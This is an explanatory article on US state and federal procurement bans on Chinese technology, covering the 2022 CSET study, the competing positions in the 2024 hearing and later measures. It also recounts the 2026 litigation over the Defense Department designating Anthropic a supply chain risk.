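Suppose a Texas state agency wants a Hikvision camera for a water treatment plant. Under the 2021 law, it can't contract with Hikvision but can buy the same model from a dealer in Austin, even though the camera would run the same software and connect to the same network. A Louisiana agency may not buy the camera from either seller, because Louisiana's law depends on who made it.

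The loophole covers the vast majority of the purchases that Corrigan and colleagues found, because the buyers dealt with distributors rather than the manufacturer. Hikvision (2023) likewise said in a statement about Myanmar that its customers abroad are usually distributors and integrators (firms that assemble and install complete systems). The Texas and Georgia bans therefore covered a kind of sale that seldom happens. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, had already published a model law based on Georgia's.

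A ban on products is difficult to apply because the buyer has to know who made the equipment. Dahua makes cameras that dozens of other companies sell under their own names. The Benton Institute's *How the FCC’s Chinese Telecoms Ban Will Impact State, Local Government* noted that officials may not realize they are using Chinese equipment when a dealer supplies it under another label.

The authors preferred Florida's order, which follows federal restrictions automatically, and recommended that clause as a model for other states. They advised against copying the parts in which Florida sets its own standards, because contractors would struggle with more than 50 different definitions of unsafe technology. An earlier Florida bill, which died in committee, would have banned products with more than 25 percent Chinese components, along with all purchases from Apple, Amazon and three other American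 companies. In Route Fifty's *States should follow feds in Chinese tech bans* (2023), Corrigan made a similar complaint about Maryland, which had banned products from the online retailer Alibaba but not those of other companies on the federal lists.

Florida's order applies to state agencies, but state governments made only 124 of the 5,680 purchases, while public schools and local governments made 4,864. Of the five measures, only Louisiana's explicitly covers schools. If another governor copied Florida's clause, it would not cover most of the purchases in the study unless the legislature or local governments extended it.

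Colorado shows the same gap. Its public bodies made 31 of the purchases, worth about $202,000. The governor's technology office told Axios (*Colorado state and local governments buying banned Chinese tech*) that it barred its own contractors from using equipment from the banned companies but had no role in local communities' purchases. The authors did not review local rules systematically, but they found one local government with its own restriction, the city of Suffolk, Virginia.

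### The flaws in Section 889

Advice to follow federal rules is useful only if the rules are sound, and the authors found serious faults in Section 889, the best known of them. It leaves old equipment in place and gives officials no way to take a company off the list, even one that has become safe.

Enforcement is also weak, because the government has far too few inspectors to check what contractors certify about their products and networks. Even an honest contractor can certify something false, since one company's components often end up inside another company's product. The Army, the Air Force and the Drug Enforcement Administration all mistakenly bought banned technology after the law took effect, some of it reportedly through an online store whose products the government is supposed to have vetted. Journalists and industry watchers, rather than the agencies, discovered these purchases.

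The authors wanted the government to rely more on the FASC's narrower orders. But as of October 2022, neither the FASC nor the Commerce Department had published a list of banned vendors, so states that wanted to follow federal guidance would mostly have been following Section 889 and the FCC's covered list.

### A published list instead of licenses

The ICTS rule could block state and local purchases of Chinese equipment without new state laws, because it applies to everyone under US jurisdiction. The Commerce Department planned to let businesses apply for a license before they bought foreign technology, so they would know the government would not later block or undo the purchase. The department estimated that up to 4.5 million American organizations import technology the rule covers. If each applied for one license a year, the department would receive about 87,000 applications a week.

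The department had 16 positions for this work and had asked Congress for 114 more. Even with all 130, each person would have had to decide about 670 applications a week. The estimate is an upper limit, since licenses were to be voluntary and many importers would never apply. Still, a tenth as many applications would have been too many for the existing staff.

Corrigan and colleagues preferred a system like Treasury sanctions, which Emily Kilcrease had proposed for the ICTS rule in a 2021 Lawfare article. Officials would publish a list of companies and products they considered dangerous, and nobody in the United States could buy the listed technology. The government would examine each product once instead of once for every buyer, and a school's purchasing officer would only have to check the list. But the list would cover only what officials had already identified, so a manufacturer might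 escape it for a while by using a new brand name.

The authors also wanted a "master list" of the bans from every federal agency. It would include the products and their makers, the legal basis for each ban, who had to obey it, and an explanation of the risk where appropriate. Corrigan later told Route Fifty that more openness about "tangible risks" would make the danger less abstract to state and local officials.

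They also urged the FCC to stop authorizing new products from companies on its covered list, which it did a month later. For equipment already in use, they asked for more federal money for rip and replace programs, to be spent first where the risk was greatest, since nobody could afford to replace everything. Where there was no money yet, they wanted the federal government to help local governments find out what equipment they had.

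### Reception

Most of the news coverage repeated the number of buyers and the contrast with the federal ban. StateScoop's *State and local govs keep using Chinese telecom products despite federal ban* also explained the Texas loophole. The articles in Axios, Fox News, Route Fifty and StateScoop contained no reply from any of the five companies. In 2018, the South China Morning Post reported that Hikvision had called the House vote on the original ban "baseless."

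On November 1, 2022, Corrigan and Kratsios published an opinion article in Foreign Policy based on the study. According to CSET's *U.S. State and Local Governments Still Buy Banned Chinese Tech* (2022), they called for a more unified defense against foreign technology threats, which they expected to protect networks and help the American technology industry. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank, later cited the study's main figure as a reason to take state lawmakers' concerns about Chinese suppliers seriously, although the newest purchases in the data were by then more than three years old.

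Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI when the study appeared. He had earlier served in the Trump administration, under which all four federal instruments began, and he later returned to government. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, identifies him as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He still held that post in November 2026, when Donovan (2026), in *What’s Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, criticized his views on research funding. The position gives him a say in technology policy, but the powers he and his co-authors wanted the government to use belong mainly to the Commerce Department, the FCC and the security agencies.

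## The 2024 case for narrower bans and what the government has done since

On February 1, 2024, Corrigan told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that removing all risky Chinese equipment from American networks would be prohibitively expensive, if it was possible at all. He also thought some of it might not be worth banning.

Corrigan argued that the danger of a device depends on the network around it, which he thought the debate had largely ignored. Compromised equipment on a military base is a very different threat to national security from the same equipment in an elementary school in rural Illinois. A poor school district that has to choose between a Hikvision camera for the playground and no camera may reasonably choose the camera, even if it knows about the risk.

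He added that Chinese hackers do not need Chinese equipment. In 2023 they used a flaw in Microsoft Outlook to read email at the State and Commerce departments and dozens of other American organizations, which a ban on Huawei or Hikvision would not have prevented. Chinese equipment may still be unsafe, but strong passwords and two-factor authentication protect against attacks with or without it and cost much less than new cameras, which matters to an office with a fixed security budget.

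In 2022 Corrigan and his co-authors had called it imperative to get the equipment out of state and local networks, although they already advised protecting a power station before a university lawn. By 2024 he gave the second point far more weight. He made four recommendations:

- The government should rely on the FASC for federal networks and the ICTS rule for everyone else, and publish the orders in one searchable "master list."
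- Congress should fully fund rip and replace programs, and perhaps extend them to other organizations that cannot afford to comply.
- Agencies should aim bans and replacement money at the sectors, networks and uses where a breach would do the most harm.
- Agencies should collect data on how well the bans work in different sectors, regions and product categories.

The first recommendation makes the third possible. Under the ICTS rule, for example, the Commerce Department could forbid certain Chinese cameras on banks' networks without restricting other buyers. Corrigan thought the two powers, if they worked, could make Section 889 and the other bans unnecessary.

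### The argument for blanket bans

Nazak Nikakhtar, a trade lawyer who ran the Commerce Department's export control bureau in the first Trump administration, argued for the opposite approach at the same hearing. In the transcript, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), she said Chinese companies work around every nuanced rule, leaving the government to chase them one at a time. She wanted to ban Chinese components and software from whole sectors, phasing in the bans so the economy could adjust. Companies say they cannot trace their suppliers, but Nikakhtar, a former government auditor, said any of them could if the law required it, by starting from a bill of materials and checking only the parts that someone could tamper with.

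Others who favor broader bans stress Chinese law. In House testimony two weeks later, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2024) pointed to China's Cybersecurity Law of 2016, which obliges network operators to give the security services technical support. On this view, data that crosses Chinese-supported networks is always exposed, wherever the equipment is. The America First Policy Institute's *The Federal Government’s Ongoing Reliance on Chinese Technology Must End* goes further, stating that the National Intelligence Law requires all Chinese companies to provide access to backdoors, though the law's text does not mention backdoors. The institute has better evidence that the government knows little about its suppliers. Federal auditors found that the Pentagon recorded 114 of 115 suppliers on F-35 contracts as American but did not investigate the hundreds of companies that supply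 each of them.

Corrigan responded mainly by pointing to the cost. The FCC's rip and replace program had $1.9 billion, but the applications that passed review totaled about $5 billion. He expected that widening the bans and helping organizations comply would cost at least tens of billions of dollars. He gave the example of a transit authority that could comply with a ban only by shutting down half its bus and rail lines. He still called bans "warranted" where the risk justified the expense.

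Nikakhtar thought industry exaggerated such costs. She noted that tariffs on more than $350 billion of Chinese goods had cost at most 0.25 percent of GDP in their first years. That was roughly $50 billion a year at the time, so it was also in the tens of billions. The comparison is loose because a tariff is not a ban. But it suggests that the two witnesses disagreed less about the total cost than about who could bear it, since a national economy can absorb a sum that would ruin a school district's technology budget.

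Her argument about competition was stronger. She said American drone makers could not enter the market because cheap Chinese drones already filled it. Corrigan agreed that the lack of alternatives was a huge part of the problem, and he wrote in his testimony that steady demand for cheap equipment keeps rivals too small to lower their prices. Bans limited to high-risk networks would leave most of that demand in place, so they suit the danger of espionage better than that of economic dependence.

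Corrigan was also vague about where to draw the line. Asked how to set priorities, he said the line lay somewhere between a parks department and a nuclear power plant and that regulators should work it out. He suggested starting with the 16 sectors that the Department of Homeland Security treats as critical infrastructure. But those sectors cover much of the economy, and the government facilities sector includes schools, so restrictions based on the list would still apply to the rural school in his own example.

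### From cameras to software

Later in 2024, Corrigan discussed the testimony on a podcast for federal technology officials, GovCIO Media's *What Government CIOs Should Know About US-China Security Threats*. According to CSET, he again recommended purchasing restrictions and general cyber hygiene.

The hearing had also covered software. In March 2023, Ivan Tsarynny, who runs the security company Feroot, had found TikTok's tracking pixels on 7.5 percent of the American business and government websites he examined. These pixels are small pieces of code that advertisers put on web pages to record what visitors do. Some government agencies did not know the code was there, although official orders had banned TikTok. When a commissioner asked whether the witnesses supported banning Chinese social media apps, Corrigan said the question was outside his expertise.

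DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 raised a similar question about AI models. GZERO Media reported on February 4, 2025, that NASA, the Navy and Congress had banned DeepSeek's models on their devices. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* adds that Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea had blocked or banned access to the app on government devices. Corrigan repeated his argument about export controls to GZERO and did not address whether the government should ban DeepSeek. Justin Sherman, another expert in the article, noted that the Commerce Department could use its ICTS powers to restrict foreign software.

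The argument about context applies well to DeepSeek. A person who uses the company's own app sends data to servers in China. A company does not have to send DeepSeek anything if it runs the model on its own computers or rents it from Microsoft or Amazon, which both offered R1 within weeks of its release. This removes the most obvious route for spying and makes Chinese law less of a concern, though the model may still have flaws or biases. A ban on the name "DeepSeek" would treat the two cases alike. However, anyone can copy and rename an open model, so a ban on downloaded copies would be even harder to enforce than a ban on relabeled cameras.

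### The FASC and the Commerce Department begin to act

At the hearing, Corrigan attributed the lack of FASC and ICTS orders to legal caution, while Nikakhtar thought officials were stalling. Within five months, in June 2024, the Commerce Department used the ICTS rule for the first time and prohibited Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States. New sales had to stop in July and updates in September. Customers could legally keep the program, but antivirus software soon loses its value without updates.

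In January 2025 the department issued a rule barring cars that contain certain communication or automated driving systems with links to China or Russia, starting with software in 2027 models and hardware in 2030 models. The rule covers particular systems in one industry, as Corrigan advised, but it applies broadly within that industry and takes effect in phases, as Nikakhtar wanted. Neither decision stopped schools from buying Hikvision cameras.

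The FASC process took longer. Its first order came in 2025, almost seven years after Congress created the council, and targeted Acronis, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software, rather than a Chinese company. Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) explains that the director of national intelligence barred intelligence agencies from buying Acronis products and ordered them to remove any they had. The General Services Administration, which runs the government's shared purchasing contracts, then removed the products from its listings.

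The public notice, reproduced in Crowell's *Off the (Supply) Chain* (2025), gives no reason for the order, so a city that uses the same software would not learn from it why intelligence agencies must not buy the product. The notice refers to a document sent to Acronis and to further information on a classified network.

The Department of Homeland Security extended the ban to civilian agencies in an order dated July 31, 2026. It publicly explained that Acronis's tools have deep access to the systems they protect, so whoever controls the tools can see and change a great deal. This fits Corrigan's emphasis on context, although here the risk comes from what the software can do on any network rather than from where it is installed. Agencies had 180 days to remove the products and 60 days to ask for an exception. According to Wiley's *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies*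 (2026), the department did not publish the notice until October 30, a month after the deadline for requesting exceptions.

The contract clauses behind these orders also produce some of the data Corrigan wanted. A contractor that finds a banned product in its federal work must report it within about three days and send more information later. Only federal contractors file these reports, so the data can't show whether hospitals or cities have stopped buying a product. The 2022 study's figures for state and local buyers end in 2021.

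### Replacement money and the FCC

Congress closed the funding gap Corrigan had described. In February 2024, when the program was about $3.1 billion short, Pallone (2024), the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the FCC, called for the additional money. The annual defense act that became law that December let the FCC borrow about $3.08 billion from the Treasury and repay it by auctioning radio frequencies. This covered the applications the FCC had already approved from small telecommunications providers. The act did not create the wider program Corrigan wanted for other organizations with tight budgets, so schools still had to pay for their own new cameras.

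Hikvision and Dahua challenged the FCC's ban on new equipment in court, arguing that the commission had no authority to put their cameras on the covered list. In April 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled that Congress had settled that question against them. But the ban on their cameras covered only certain purposes, including the surveillance of critical infrastructure, and the court found the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure unjustifiably broad because it included almost anything connected to the 16 critical sectors. The judges struck down the definition and told the FCC to write a narrower one. Two months earlier Corrigan had proposed the same 16 sectors as a place to start. The ruling shows that limiting a ban to those sectors does little to narrow it unless regulators also say which systems within a sector matter.

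In October 2025 the FCC extended its restrictions, voting to refuse authorization to new devices that contain certain components from companies on the covered list. It also created a way to stop further sales of models it had already approved, which addressed a gap Corrigan had mentioned in his testimony. In December 2025 it added new drone models made in any foreign country to the list, unless the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security clears them. This is much closer to Nikakhtar's approach than to Corrigan's, because the same rule applies to a farmer's drone and a police department's, and to drones from allied countries.

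### The states and the missing master list

States continued to write their own rules. In 2023 Florida made its public agencies stop using drones from manufacturers it had not approved, which grounded many Chinese models that police and fire departments relied on. The legislature set aside $25 million to help replace them, the kind of cost Corrigan had warned a broad ban would bring. In early 2025 the governors of Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices. Corrigan had wanted states to follow federal lists, but there was no government-wide federal ban on DeepSeek.

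The government did not create the single public list in the form he proposed. Since December 2023, contractors have had to check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for orders under the 2018 act. Anyone can download the list of these orders, but it covers only that act. A purchasing officer who wants to know whether a camera is safe to buy must also check Section 889, the FCC's covered list, the Commerce Department's decisions and any state rules.

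Congress has made the task harder by adding more bans. The America First Policy Institute identifies 19 laws, orders and lists that relate to Chinese technology in government purchasing. Several came after the 2022 study, including restrictions on semiconductors, batteries, drones and lidar, the laser sensors that help vehicles measure distance. Corrigan had hoped that the FASC and the Commerce Department would make separate statutes unnecessary.

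In June 2026, federal officials proposed changes to the main purchasing regulation, including its Part 40 on information and supply chain security, according to CGP's *Friday Flash* (2026), a newsletter for government contractors. Inside Government Contracts describes the proposal as a consolidation of requirements in that area. This would help contractors find their obligations, but it would not give schools or hospitals a list of unsafe products. In January 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Acquisition Security Council Improvement Act of 2026* (2026) proposed changes to the FASC itself, including new definitions of the companies and orders it deals with.

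### The supply chain case against Anthropic

In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used supply chain law against an American company, Anthropic, by declaring it a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to remove restrictions on the military's use of its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. The Yale Journal on Regulation noted that the department could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement channels instead.

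The government's measures went well beyond the disputed contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using Anthropic's products. They also barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

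Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, applies to defense purchases and refers to the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, refers to the risk from "any person." It comes from Title 2 of the SECURE Technology Act, the same title that created the FASC, but it lets an agency exclude a supplier without the council's recommendation.

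In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic under the first statute in March and again on August 27, 2026, when she decided all but one of the company's claims in its favor. She called the government's record "slim" and found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation.

The company lost under the second legal basis. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, and thought the financial harm to one company was relatively contained. On September 25 the court denied Anthropic's petitions. The two rulings removed one legal basis for the exclusion but left the other in place.

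The dispute in Washington was over the meaning of "supply chain risk." The 2018 act refers to people who might sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that this describes hostile states and other bad actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology industry group, explains that the majority considered Anthropic's conduct without requiring bad motives, because to "manipulate" a product can simply mean to control it skillfully. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the act as aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that the majority's definition covers any contractor willing to enforce limits on its product that the department considers unreasonable.

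Thayer (2026), who supports the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military cannot plan around an essential AI system if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker one for barring a desk manufacturer with a Pentagon contract from using Claude in its own offices.

Corrigan's testimony dealt with foreign technology and did not discuss a case like this. He favored flexible powers because officials can target them precisely and update them without new legislation. The same flexibility let one department exclude a domestic supplier during a contract dispute with that supplier. Section 889 is much more rigid, but officials can add a company to it only if they reasonably believe the company has ties to the Chinese government, and the ICTS rule requires a link to a foreign adversary. The 2018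 act has no such limit. A FASC order involves more officials than the designation of Anthropic did, but the council uses the same definition of supply chain risk, so the court's broad reading could apply to its orders as well.
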